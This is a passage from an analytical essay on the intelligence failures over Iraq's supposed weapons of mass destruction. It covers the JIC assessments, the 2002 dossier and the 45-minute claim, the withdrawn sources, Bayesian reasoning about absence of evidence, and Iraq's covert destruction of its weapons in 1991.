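The JIC was already inclined to suspect Iraq when the inspectors left. Until about 1995 it had been lowering its estimates of what Iraq could produce, but it grew more suspicious as Iraq stalled and deceived UNSCOM. Butler saw signs that the JIC had drifted into worst-case estimates without always telling readers. A general deciding whether to issue gas masks needs a worst-case estimate of what Iraq might have. But a minister who mistakes it for a best guess will overrate the danger, and an analyst who starts from last year's worst case will carry the exaggeration forward.

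Butler also thought that analysts had overreacted to underestimating Iraq before the 1991 war, because they did not want to repeat the mistake. This can only be part of the explanation, because the biggest surprise of 1991 was the nuclear program, and Butler was impressed by the JIC's nuclear assessments in the following years. The nuclear analysts had considered rival explanations and openly corrected their past errors. The chemical and biological analysts had a harder job, since chemical and biological weapons programs can be hidden in ordinary factories. But Butler thought these analysts held Iraq's declarations to a different standard of proof and were too ready to disbelieve them.

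### Old reports, new judgment

In April 2000 the JIC warned that its knowledge of Iraq was limited and had shrunk since UNSCOM left. It thought Iraq was probably still developing chemical and biological weapons but did not know whether the work was speeding up. Yet in the key judgments, the part ministers were most likely to read, it claimed "clear evidence" of continuing biological work, including production. That claim rested mainly on Curveball, whose story of mobile factories had reached London only days earlier. The JIC wrote in the body of the same paper that it had no other evidence of mobile production. Curveball therefore raised the British biological assessment, as he did the American one.

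In 2000 the JIC thought it had little chance of detecting biological production or small batches of chemical agent, with or without inspectors, but it still expected to see signs of large-scale chemical production even without them. By September 2002 it no longer did, and wrote that even the start of large-scale production would probably go undetected. So the absence of such signs, which in 2000 was a reason to doubt that Iraq was making chemical weapons in quantity, was no longer a reason for the JIC to doubt it.

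Officials who had to defend the policy in public had little new information to cite. In April 2001 Tim Dowse, head of the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, complained to the JIC's chairman that the public case rested entirely on information from before Operation Desert Fox and showed "signs of too much recycling." Defence analysts had looked for something newer, but the results were disappointing. Dowse wrote that the government would have to rely on "clever re-packaging" if there was nothing more to say.

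Two weeks later, on May 10, the JIC issued the assessment that both inquiries saw as a change in its thinking. The JIC called its knowledge of events since December 1998 "patchy" but judged that Iraq was "becoming bolder" in its banned work. It thought the absence of inspectors and Iraq's growing income from illegal trade had contributed to this.

This was sound for missiles, because the JIC had good evidence that Iraq was trying to extend their range. The chemical evidence was much weaker, mainly two reports from new sources about work on the nerve agent VX, plus signs that Iraq was restoring an old chemical plant. The VX reports covered the years up to 1998, when UNSCOM was still in the country, so even if true they could not show that Iraq had done more since the inspectors left. The nuclear judgment rested on two people without direct, current knowledge, and Butler thought the JIC had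 given them too much weight. Sir John Scarlett, who became the JIC's chairman that September, later described the assessment to the Iraq Inquiry as "a fairly firm judgement based on limited intelligence," which also took account of Iraq's past deceptions.

### "Sporadic and patchy"

In February 2002 the JIC estimated that Iraq could make significant quantities of biological agent within days, rather than the weeks it had estimated before. Analysts had looked more closely at the mobile factories Curveball described, and Iraq had refurbished a site where it once did biological work.

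The JIC's staff prepared the March 15 assessment for Blair's meeting with President Bush in Texas. The words "sporadic and patchy" appeared in the main text but not in the key judgments, and the same passage said it was "clear" that Iraq was still pursuing a policy of acquiring weapons of mass destruction. When the Iraq Inquiry asked Blair years later about his phrase "beyond doubt," he pointed to that sentence and argued that writing "it was clear" would have had the same impact. But the JIC had applied "clear" to Iraq's policy, not to the production of weapons that Blair described to the public.

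The March assessment was more cautious about chemical weapons than the one from May 2001. Julian Miller, who headed the staff that drafted the assessments, thought this was because a different group of experts had weighed the evidence slightly differently. That spring, American satellite analysts noticed the tanker truck at al Musayyib and began to infer that production had resumed.

The British were also more careful about the aluminum tubes. They knew early on that Iraq would have to rework the tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges, and the JIC wrote that it had "no definitive intelligence" that the aluminum was for a nuclear program. The committee still judged that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons, but consistently held that Iraq could not make one by itself while sanctions remained effective.

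*Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that Butler found the intelligence of March 2002 "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaching the UN's disarmament resolutions. At a meeting with Blair in July 2002, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw ranked Iraq as the least dangerous of four countries with worrying weapons programs, after Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### The judgment of September 9

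On August 21 the JIC admitted that it knew "little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological warfare] work since late 1998". In the same paper it judged that Saddam "would order" the use of these weapons at some point in a war, which assumes that he had them. JIC members had relied mainly on their own judgment, along with one human source. The Ministry of Defence had asked what Saddam might do if attacked, and it was sensible to plan for the worst, but the JIC had again stated a precaution as if it were a finding.

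Nine days later the Defence Intelligence Staff, the ministry's own analysts, suggested a calculation for a public dossier on Iraq. They did not know where Iraq was doing any chemical or biological work. But they wrote that if it had made only a few liters of agent a day in the 1,200 or so days since UNSCOM left, it could have built up a considerable stockpile. At five liters a day, it would have had 6,000 liters. The daily rate was an assumption, so the calculated stockpile grew with every day that inspectors were away, whether or not Iraq was making anything.

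On September 4, just after new reports had come in, the JIC discussed a heavily qualified draft on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons. Miller recalled that one member wanted the committee to be very clear with ministers, and that those present agreed that Saddam had the weapons and would be ready to use them. The final version, dated September 9, began with that judgment. Later in it, the JIC still cautioned that "intelligence remains limited" and that much of the paper was its own assessment.

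Butler was struck by how thin the new evidence was. He identified four influential reports from three sources. One report passed on remarks by senior Iraqis, most of whom assumed that the weapons existed and had no direct knowledge of them. Two came from a man with a good record on other subjects, who said it was "common knowledge" in his circle that Iraq was producing chemical agent. The second of these largely repeated the first. The last report described mobile equipment for growing biological agents. The JIC thought it confirmed Curveball's account, but Butler thought it only complemented that account.

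Some of these people may have been sincere, but officials in a secretive dictatorship can all believe in weapons that none of them has seen, and their agreement is then weak evidence. Miller's staff were badly placed to notice this problem because the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, usually told them only whether a source was new or established, whether he was reliable, and whether he had direct knowledge. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that just before the invasion he was still asking how many separate lines of reporting there were.

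### The 45-minute claim

One of the new reports came from an established SIS source who relayed what someone else had told him. The JIC concluded from it on September 9 that Iraqi units might already hold chemical and biological munitions and be able to fire them in 20 to 45 minutes. This claim was about how quickly soldiers could fire munitions they already had, and it provided little evidence that they had any.

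The wording became more certain as officials drafted the public dossier. In the September 16 draft, the Iraqi military "may be able" to deploy the weapons within 45 minutes. In the published text they "are able" to do so, and the claim appears four times, including in Blair's foreword. Readers could not tell whether it referred to battlefield artillery shells or long-range missiles. Iain Duncan Smith, the leader of the opposition, cited it in Parliament while arguing that Saddam had the means to threaten Britain. The Independent reported that Butler concluded the claim should not have been in the dossier.

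### The dossier of September 24

The government had been working since February on a public dossier about weapons programs in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. In March it narrowed the dossier to Iraq and then put off publishing it. Blair announced on September 3 that the dossier would appear within weeks, as the press speculated that he had already decided on war. His office put Scarlett in charge so that it would carry the JIC's authority.

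During the drafting, on September 11, SIS circulated a report from a new source "on trial." The source reported that Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents and had built more facilities around the country. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, told Scarlett that the source had "phenomenal access" and might deliver a disc "with everything in it." Dearlove briefed Blair the next day, and later said he had warned him that the source was unproven. SIS had no contact with the Iraqi official who had supposedly provided the information. It restricted the report so tightly that the government's chemical and biological weapons experts did not see it.

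Dearlove insisted afterward that he had kept this material out of the dossier. The Iraq Inquiry found that Scarlett and Miller still relied on it for assurance when they wrote that Iraq had "continued to produce" chemical and biological agents. Both accounts can be true, because a drafter can leave out a secret report's details and still write more confidently because of it.

Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff thought parts of the draft were too certain. The drafters discussed some of their objections, but the head of defence intelligence approved the text. Two of the experts put their doubts in writing, but the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the JIC's other members knew of these doubts. In Washington, by contrast, officials who read the classified National Intelligence Estimate could see that INR had dissented and why.

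The drafters also removed some reassuring qualifications, much as the CIA did in its own public paper. An early version of the foreword acknowledged that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version left this out. Another draft said Saddam was willing to use chemical and biological weapons if he thought his regime was under threat. Scarlett's staff cut that condition after Blair's chief of staff questioned the passage. Scarlett defended the cut as his own professional judgment, based on recent reports that Saddam also valued the weapons as a way to dominate his neighbors. But the JIC had written two weeks earlier that Saddam was unlikely to use the weapons before an attack on Iraq.

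According to the Iraq Inquiry, the government's public statements had since late 2001 been more certain than the JIC's assessments. The Inquiry concluded that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or still trying to develop nuclear ones, and that the JIC should have told Blair so. It did not question that Blair believed what he wrote.

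Butler found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence," as RFE/RL reported, and the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But Lord Hutton, a judge who had investigated the death of a government weapons expert, thought that suggestions from Blair's press staff might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett, according to an essay published by the British Academy.

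### The sources SIS withdrew

SIS eventually withdrew three streams of reporting, including the reports from the source on trial. In a second report on September 23, that source described chemical agents stored in linked hollow glass spheres. One reader pointed out that this resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*. By mid-February 2003, a month before the invasion, SIS had learned that the source had been lying to it for some time, but it did not tell Blair's office. In April, SIS reissued his reports to a wider group of officials, with some added cautions. In June, it met the Iraqi official who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied having done so. SIS withdrew the reports that July without notifying Blair's office, and Blair learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's review the following year.

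In September 2004 SIS withdrew the reporting behind the 45-minute claim because it suspected people in the reporting chain had invented or distorted the information. The next day it withdrew everything from Curveball. SIS had first gained direct access to him early that year and found that the original reports had left out important details. The mobile units he described would have made a slurry that did not keep for long, so they were better suited to starting production quickly in a crisis than to stockpiling. Butler concluded that if SIS had been able to question Curveball from 2000 onward, the JIC would not have had its main evidence that Iraq held recently made biological agent. Two other sources still seemed reliable after the war, and their reports had been less alarming.

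When the JIC discussed its record in December 2004, one argument raised was that many of its judgments would have been reasonable even without the withdrawn reports, because they also drew on UNSCOM's findings. This is a fair defense of the belief that Iraq might have kept some weapons from before 1991, but a poor one of the claim that Iraq was making new weapons. UNSCOM could not have known what Iraq did after December 1998, and the JIC had depended heavily on sources that SIS no longer trusted.

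## How did missing evidence come to count as evidence of hiding?

In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies acknowledged that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts." They blamed Iraq's "vigorous" denial and deception, the intelligence term for a target's efforts to hide facts and plant false ones. The Senate committee objected that policymakers could learn from this caveat only that Iraq's programs might be bigger than the agencies had judged, and not that analysts lacked the information to tell a hidden program from a dormant one.

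### A hypothesis in search of evidence

For years the agencies had predicted that Iraq would go back to making weapons once inspections and sanctions ended. After the inspectors left, analysts began looking for the activity they had predicted, and their presumption became, in the committee's words, "a hypothesis in search of evidence." The prediction was reasonable given Iraq's record, but analysts and collectors mishandled the information that came in afterward.

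Analysts valued informants who said that weapons work was continuing, and assumed that those who denied it were lying or ignorant. A former manager on the CIA's Iraq task force told the committee that, in retrospect, the agency had tended to dismiss denials as the party line. This was partly reasonable, since a loyal Iraqi official would have denied the programs whether or not they existed. But exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam had just as strong a motive to claim that the programs were real. Because analysts discounted only the denials, almost nothing a human source said could have made them think the programs were less likely to exist.

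Iraq often bought dual-use goods through front companies, which it also used to buy entirely legitimate goods. Analysts also treated this secrecy as suspicious, arguing that Iraq would not have hidden the dual-use purchases if the goods were for legitimate use. Analysts who followed the UN's Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian supplies, knew several reasons why Iraq bought legitimate goods this way: the UN often refused goods that had a possible weapons use, its procedures were slow, and murky deals made it easier for Iraqi managers to take a cut.

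The people who wrote the collectors' instructions also assumed that the weapons existed. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a study by four former senior intelligence officers, describes a long list of information needs that the CIA's weapons center issued at about the time of the estimate. The center wanted to expose gaps in what the agencies knew about programs they believed to be active. It found many gaps, but nobody took these as a reason to doubt that the programs were active. This follows from how the center had put the question, because a collector who is asked where the stocks are can report either a location or nothing, and if he finds nothing, he will probably conclude that he has to keep looking.

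Analysts added caveats about the lack of direct intelligence, and had to add more as time went on. According to Kerr and colleagues, this never prompted the agencies to review their basic assumptions, and "heavily qualified judgments" became accepted fact.

The Senate committee thought that the failure to find clear reports of weapons work should have made analysts question whether Iraq was doing any. Instead, analysts attributed the lack of reports to denial and deception. But the evidence for a vigorous campaign of deception was also weak. Iraq was certainly hiding some activity, though the reports did not make clear what it was hiding or why. So analysts used the hiding to explain why they could not see the programs, and the programs to explain what Iraq was hiding. The committee called this a self-reinforcing premise. No result could count against it, because analysts took reports of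 weapons work as confirmation that the programs existed and a lack of reports as confirmation that Iraq was hiding them well.

This reasoning persisted after the war. Kerr and colleagues finished their study in July 2004, when the Iraq Survey Group had been searching for a year without finding stockpiles. They criticized the agencies' untested assumptions, but in explaining why spies had learned so little, they wrote that the Iraqis "took pains to carefully hide their WMD programs." They may have meant the real programs of earlier years, but a simpler explanation for the spies' poor results is that there was very little to learn.

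The committee called the general pattern "group think," a term the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in the 1970s for groups whose members bend their opinions toward what they take to be the consensus. It noted that the agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate, and that nobody used them to ask whether Iraq had active programs at all. The term fits but doesn't explain much, because analysts could dissent when they saw a reason to. Those at the Energy Department and INR argued openly with the CIA over the aluminum tubes, yet even INR accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

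Analysts did take a lack of evidence seriously when policymakers repeatedly asked them for links between Saddam and al-Qaeda. They searched exhaustively, and Kerr and colleagues report that the analysts stood by their judgment that there was no operational relationship. Iraq would have had strong reasons to hide such a relationship too. Analysts probably treated the missing evidence differently here because they had not started out convinced that the relationship existed.

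### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a new observation should change a belief. The CIA had known about it for decades. According to an article released by the CIA, one of its offices built a simulation around the rule in 1967, using crises from recent history. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick attributed the interest to analysts usually having to work from incomplete evidence.

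The rule starts with how probable a hypothesis seemed before the observation. The analyst then asks how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a striking observation should leave belief unchanged.

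The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has an active weapons program. A year passes and nobody obtains clear evidence of one. With inspectors in the country, a real program would have a 30 percent chance of going unnoticed for the year. If there were no program, the chance of a year with no clear evidence would be 95 percent, with the other 5 percent allowing for false alarms.

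The table uses 100 hypothetical countries like Iraq, of which 80 have a weapons program and 20 do not. It gives the number that would show no sign of a program, first with inspectors and then without them. Without inspectors, a real program has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed.

| | Silent countries with a program | Silent countries without one | Chance that a silent country has a program |
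|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors present | 24 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 24 in 43, or 56 percent |
| Inspectors gone | 72 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 72 in 91, or 79 percent |

With inspectors present, a year without evidence of a weapons program should lower the analyst's confidence that one exists from 80 percent to 56. Once inspectors are gone, such a year should hardly matter, so the agencies were right not to find the lack of evidence after 1998 very reassuring. But the analyst's confidence should still fall a little, because a country without a program is slightly more likely to show no evidence of one than a country that has one.

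Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives a more everyday example. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, probably no bear has visited. But suppose a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. Then the snow will be clear whether or not a bear came, so checking it is pointless. Iraqi denial and deception was supposed to work the same way. If it worked perfectly, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and an analyst who found nothing should have been no more or less confident than before that Iraq had weapons programs.

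Losing access also makes positive reports less valuable, which is easier to overlook. In the invented example with inspectors present, 56 of the 80 countries with a program would be detected, and one of the other 20 would produce a false alarm. A report of weapons work would therefore be right 56 times in 57. Without inspectors, only eight programs would be detected, and a report would be right eight times in nine. If heavier use of satellites and defectors doubled the false alarms from one to two, a report would be right eight times in ten, leaving the analyst exactly as sure as before he read it. An agency that says its sources are too poor for a lack of evidence to mean much should be equally wary of what those sources do report. In 2002 the agencies gave little weight to the lack of evidence but a good deal to Curveball and a tanker truck.

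### Why the mistake is tempting

A correct inference closely resembles the analysts' mistake. Suppose, using the same invented numbers with inspectors present, that 20 of the 80 programs are well hidden and 60 are badly hidden. A well-hidden program has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed for a year, and a badly hidden one has a 10 percent chance. After a silent year, the remaining possibilities are 18 countries with well-hidden programs, six with badly hidden programs, and 19 with no program.

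An analyst should now think that if Iraq has a program, it is probably well hidden, since 18 of the remaining 24 programs are. The chance of a well-hidden program has even risen, from 20 percent to about 42 percent (18 in 43). But the chance that Iraq has any program has fallen from 80 percent to 56 percent.

Someone who never doubted that the program existed would use only the part of this calculation about how well Iraq hid it. After each year without evidence, he would conclude that Iraq was better at hiding than he had thought. That follows from his premise, but he would be wrong to leave out the 19 countries with nothing to hide. Many of the analysts probably reasoned this way, since the committee found no sign that they had seriously considered other explanations for the gaps in Iraq's accounts.

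### When silence did reveal a secret program

A lack of detectable activity can raise belief in a hidden program if a country with a program would show less activity than a country without one. This is possible only if a country without a program would normally show some.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to an anniversary notice, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from some recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on an atomic weapon and that their results were now secret. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb. The following year, with Soviet intelligence confirming the Western work, the authorities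 recalled him from the front.

Flyorov was right about the journals. According to APS News (2024), the editors of *Physical Review* held back papers relevant to the American bomb project for fear that German scientists would use them, and published them only in 1946. American physicists had also not responded to Flyorov's own discovery. The bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

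Even so, the inference was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because the war could also explain the missing papers. Time (1942) reported that technical journals had become up to 50 percent thinner, and that nearly three in four physicists were working on military problems, compared with one in four a year earlier. Research on the atom had largely stopped, at least in public. A country with no bomb project would therefore also have published much less nuclear physics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear papers were 95 percent likely to disappear if there was a bomb project and 30 percent likely to disappear if physicists had only moved to radar work. Someone who had thought a bomb project 20 percent likely should then have raised that estimate to about 44 percent. That would have justified asking the spies to investigate, but it was much weaker evidence than what they found.

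Flyorov had a baseline because physicists had been publishing on fission before the war and would have been expected to continue. Iraq had no comparable body of public work on nerve agents that could suddenly stop. If Iraq had no weapons programs, it would produce no real evidence of them, and a hidden program could not produce less. Analysts could have looked for gaps like the one Flyorov noticed, such as scientists vanishing from their usual jobs. The estimate claimed that Iraq had recently regrouped and strengthened its nuclear staff, but the committee found that the reports showed only former nuclear scientists still working at their old organizations.

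In the same year as Flyorov's letter, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, drew a similar conclusion without any such baseline. Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, and Warren took this as a sign that Americans were "being lulled into a false sense of security." The lack of sabotage was weak evidence against his theory. A secret network of saboteurs might well have waited for the right moment, but people who weren't saboteurs were even less likely to commit sabotage.

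### What could properly raise the estimate

Some increase in suspicion after 1998 was justified, because the inspectors' departure gave Iraq a new opportunity. Suppose that an Iraq with no program had a 10 percent chance of starting one in each year without inspectors. An analyst who began 80 percent confident that Iraq had a program would be 82 percent confident after a year for this reason alone. Finding no evidence of a program that year would lower his estimate to 81 percent. If he repeated this for four years, treating each year's lack of findings as separate evidence, he would end at about 84 percent, compared with 87 percent if he had ignored the lack of findings.

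The estimate would thus have risen during four years without news, which from the outside looks just like taking silence for proof. The difference lies in what the analyst relies on. In the invented example, he relies on an assumed 10 percent chance of a restart, which he can state and colleagues can dispute. They might point out that sanctions were still in force, or that Iraq had lost much of its equipment. The British calculation of a possible 6,000-liter stockpile rested on a similar assumption about what Iraq had the opportunity to do.

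Ambiguous purchases could also raise the estimate, but by less when they had a likely innocent explanation. Iraq's order for aluminum tubes was a fair reason for more suspicion until the Energy Department's analysts matched the tubes to Iraq's rockets. After that, the order was nearly as likely without a nuclear program as with one, so it should have counted as only weak evidence.

Signs of concealment also had some value as evidence, but only if someone had observed them. If inspectors saw officials carrying files out of a back door, they learned something about those officials. An analyst who had seen no files and inferred that officials must be hiding them had no new evidence. Even real concealment is weak evidence of weapons if the government also hides things for other reasons, as Iraq did with its purchases.

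Old evidence could not justify raising the estimate a second time. The 550 missing mustard shells, Iraq's lies before 1995 and the surprise of 1991 were good reasons to suspect Iraq, but analysts knew about all of them when the inspectors left, and the 80 percent estimate already took them into account.

Repeated reports from one source raise a similar problem. Suppose that each of three reports is twice as likely if Iraq has a program as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, an analyst who starts out 80 percent confident that the program exists should multiply his odds by eight, which brings him to 97 percent. If all three come from one man repeating himself, the odds should only double, which brings him to 89 percent. Kerr and colleagues found that American clandestine reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed they had more confirmation than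 they did.

An analyst who avoided all these mistakes might still have concluded in 2002 that Iraq probably had some kind of weapons program, and been wrong. Wolf, in *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence*, reasonably argues that if the evidence made it five to one that Iraq had the weapons, finding none would hardly show that the estimate was bad, because unlikely things happen. But the agencies did not publish an estimate like that. They wrote with high confidence that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, and a reader would not have taken this to mean that they expected to be wrong one time in six. The invented figures fit better with Jervis (2010), who thinks, in *Why Intelligence Fails*, that better analysis would have produced less certain judgments rather than different ones.

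### Three steps at 70 percent

Much of the uncertainty was lost through layering, in which analysts based one judgment on another. The committee objected that readers could not see how many uncertain steps a conclusion rested on. It did not object to chains of inference themselves, which analysts need to connect scattered reports.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA training text, collects articles that Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes a scenario of three events, each with a 70 percent chance of occurring. The chance that all three occur is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or slightly over 34 percent, and a fourth event at 70 percent would reduce it to 24 percent. People tend to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so the scenario still feels 70 percent likely. Adding a plausible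 detail can make it feel more convincing, even though the addition can only make it less probable.

The al Musayyib chain had the same form. Suppose analysts were 70 percent sure that the truck was there to support chemical munitions, 70 percent sure that moving such munitions meant new production, and 70 percent sure that any new production had made the stockpile much larger. Each step would be probable, but the chance that all three were right would be about one in three.

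The chance that the stockpile had grown is somewhat higher than this, because Iraq could have been making chemical weapons somewhere else even if the truck was there to put out fires. If analysts thought there was a 10 percent chance of a much larger stockpile when the chain failed, the total would be about 41 percent. That is still too low to write that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the last year.

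Doubts can also get lost in the wording between one step and the next. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* reports an experiment with an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week." He said he had meant about a 30 percent chance. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article thought the chance was about 80 percent, and until then they had believed they agreed. If she had based a new paper on that sentence, she would have started from a much higher probability than he had intended, and neither would have noticed.

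Heuer also warned, in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, that "we seldom take the absence of evidence into account." The agencies had this warning in print three years before the estimate.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," a slogan many people associate with Iraq, comes from a nineteenth-century argument about glaciers. Geologists were debating how foreign boulders had ended up in England, and a skeptic asked why an ice sheet that carried them would have left no ridge of debris at its edge. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard replied that such a ridge might already have been found, and that in any case the lack of one would not be evidence against the ice sheet. He credited the slogan to his fellow geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it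 would have left traces in innumerable places and had not.

Bell was not necessarily contradicting himself. One missing ridge proves little if ridges often fail to form or survive, but a sea that covered a whole country should have left marks almost everywhere. The philosopher Elliott Sober put the distinction in terms of probability. A failed search is strong evidence against something if the search would very probably have found it, and very weak evidence otherwise. The slogan is literally false, but it is close enough to the truth when the search was poor. In the invented example, it fits the fall from 80 percent to 79 but not the fall from 80 to 56.

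US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld used the slogan at NATO headquarters on June 6, 2002, while answering a general question about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction (Rumsfeld 2002, *Press Conference*). He said he had gone back over old intelligence on important countries and checked how long the United States had taken to learn of significant events. In some cases it had taken two years, and in others as many as 13. He concluded that threat assessments left out the "unknown unknowns," the things that nobody knew they didn't know. Stephens presents the slogan as a comment on UN inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq, but no inspectors were in Iraq at the time.

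This is good evidence that agencies miss things. But he started with events that had really happened and asked how late the agencies had learned of them, so his method could not have found a weapons program that they believed in but that did not exist. A history of late discoveries is a reason to consider a wider range of possibilities, including that the agencies were too suspicious.

In notes for the NATO ministers' meeting that day, Rumsfeld also made a separate argument about decisions, that "absolute proof cannot be precondition for action." A government may reasonably act against a danger it thinks only 20 percent likely, if the harm would be great enough to justify acting, but it then has to say that it is acting on a 20 percent risk. Rumsfeld claimed much more than a risk. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld says West must act against terrorist threat without 'absolute proof'*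 reports that in London, just before the NATO meeting, he said there was "not a doubt in the world" that Iraq's weapons programs matured with every month that went by. His argument about unknown unknowns was a reason to doubt that claim too.

The slogan was at least nearly right in June 2002, when nobody was inspecting Iraq. It became less accurate in November, when inspectors returned and began to search. By January 2003 Rumsfeld was going further, telling reporters that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation," according to the Department of Defense transcript, *DoD News Briefing* (2003). He added that Iraq had designed its programs to continue during inspections, and that it was up to Iraq to show inspectors where the weapons were.

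He was careful to speak of non-cooperation and not of weapons, but his argument works only for someone who already knows that the weapons exist. If Iraq had weapons, the inspectors' failure to find any showed that it had not fully cooperated, but even a fully cooperative government could not have led them to weapons that did not exist.

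## Why did Iraq behave as if it were hiding weapons?

Iraq was uncooperative for most of the 1990s, lying to inspectors, keeping them out of buildings and driving equipment away as they arrived, so the agencies had real grounds for suspicion. In January 2006 the CIA reviewed this history in a 16-page paper, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive made public in 2012. The paper concluded that analysts had caught Iraq in genuine deceptions but misread the reasons for them.

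### The secret destruction of 1991

In the spring of 1991, weeks before the first inspections, Iraq's senior weapons scientists advised telling the inspectors everything, because thousands of people had worked in the programs and the inspectors would have the right to go anywhere. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the programs, overruled the scientists and decided that Iraq would declare only what it thought outsiders already knew. Iraq could not hide much about its chemical weapons and missiles, because it had used them in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Kamal ordered his staff to hide the programs that outsiders knew less about. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, described the scientists' advice and Kamal's decision in a lecture based on captured government records and the private papers of Iraqi officials.

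The plan failed almost immediately. Inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks leaving a military base with equipment useful only in a nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis a way out by suggesting that perhaps they had interpreted the UN resolution differently. They denied having a nuclear weapons program, but a few days later admitted that one had existed.

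Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that the inspectors did not know about. Handing them over would have proved that it had lied again, so Iraqi units secretly burned the weapons, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground. They also destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction, according to a CIA retrospective quoted in the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*. *Time* reported that the CIA's reviewers thought the Iraqi leaders had panicked.

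Iraq had got rid of nearly all its banned weapons, as the Security Council required, but in a way it could never fully prove. Several Iraqi officials later explained, independently of one another, that they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons nobody knew about. Saddam said in custody that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When his interrogator asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything, he called this a very good question and didn't answer it.

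In October 1991 CIA analysts judged that Iraq, in obstructing the inspectors, almost certainly cared more about keeping its future options open than about hiding past misdeeds. This was a sensible view at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, also thought at first that Saddam was hiding things in order to restart the nuclear program later. By 1993 Obeidi had changed his mind because the inspectors had stripped Iraq of the machinery it would have needed. He now saw the deceptions more as a reaction to foreign pressure. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the CIA never seriously reconsidered its view.

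Iraq even hid some evidence that would have helped its case. Inspectors wanted to know what had become of its Scud missile propellant, and Iraq had documents about how it had used and destroyed it. Iraq concealed them because they would also have shown that it had been making one of the ingredients itself before 1991. An inspector who noticed that documents were missing could easily have concluded that Iraq still had the propellant.

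### The chicken farm

Iraq would deny something until inspectors proved it, then admit that and little more, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat." A 1998 Washington Institute commentary argued that Saddam saw no reason to cooperate when he saw no threat of force.

By the spring of 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons program, and Saddam's advisers argued about what to do. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it to help France and Russia argue for easing UN sanctions. Kamal warned that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so a confession would lead inspectors to reopen every file they had closed. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents in quantity but denied ever putting them into weapons. Braut-Hegghammer calls this claim ridiculous, since no one makes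 tons of anthrax without a use in mind, but it made sense as a way to keep inspectors from reopening the other files.

On August 7 Kamal fled to Jordan after quarreling with Saddam's relatives, and he was soon talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Nobody in Baghdad knew how much he would reveal. Within a week, the head of the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors had written a report on which secrets Kamal knew and which of them Iraq had already declared. Officials then packed hidden documents, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on Kamal's chicken farm. On August 18 an Iraqi security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

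The officials wanted the inspectors to believe that Kamal had hidden everything himself. The CIA later judged that moving the papers to the farm was "a genuine attempt to come clean on programs albeit while saving face." According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA also concluded from captured documents and interviews that Iraq's major concealment operations ended that year. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the reviewers' judgment that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate."

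At the time, the boxes made Iraq look worse, because they contained proof of biological bombs and missile warheads that surprised even the inspectors. Distrust was understandable, since the government had confessed by planting evidence on a defector's farm. But over the next few years, inspectors worked through the documents and found no current weapons, which gave analysts good reason to revisit their view. The CIA's reviewers thought analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed.

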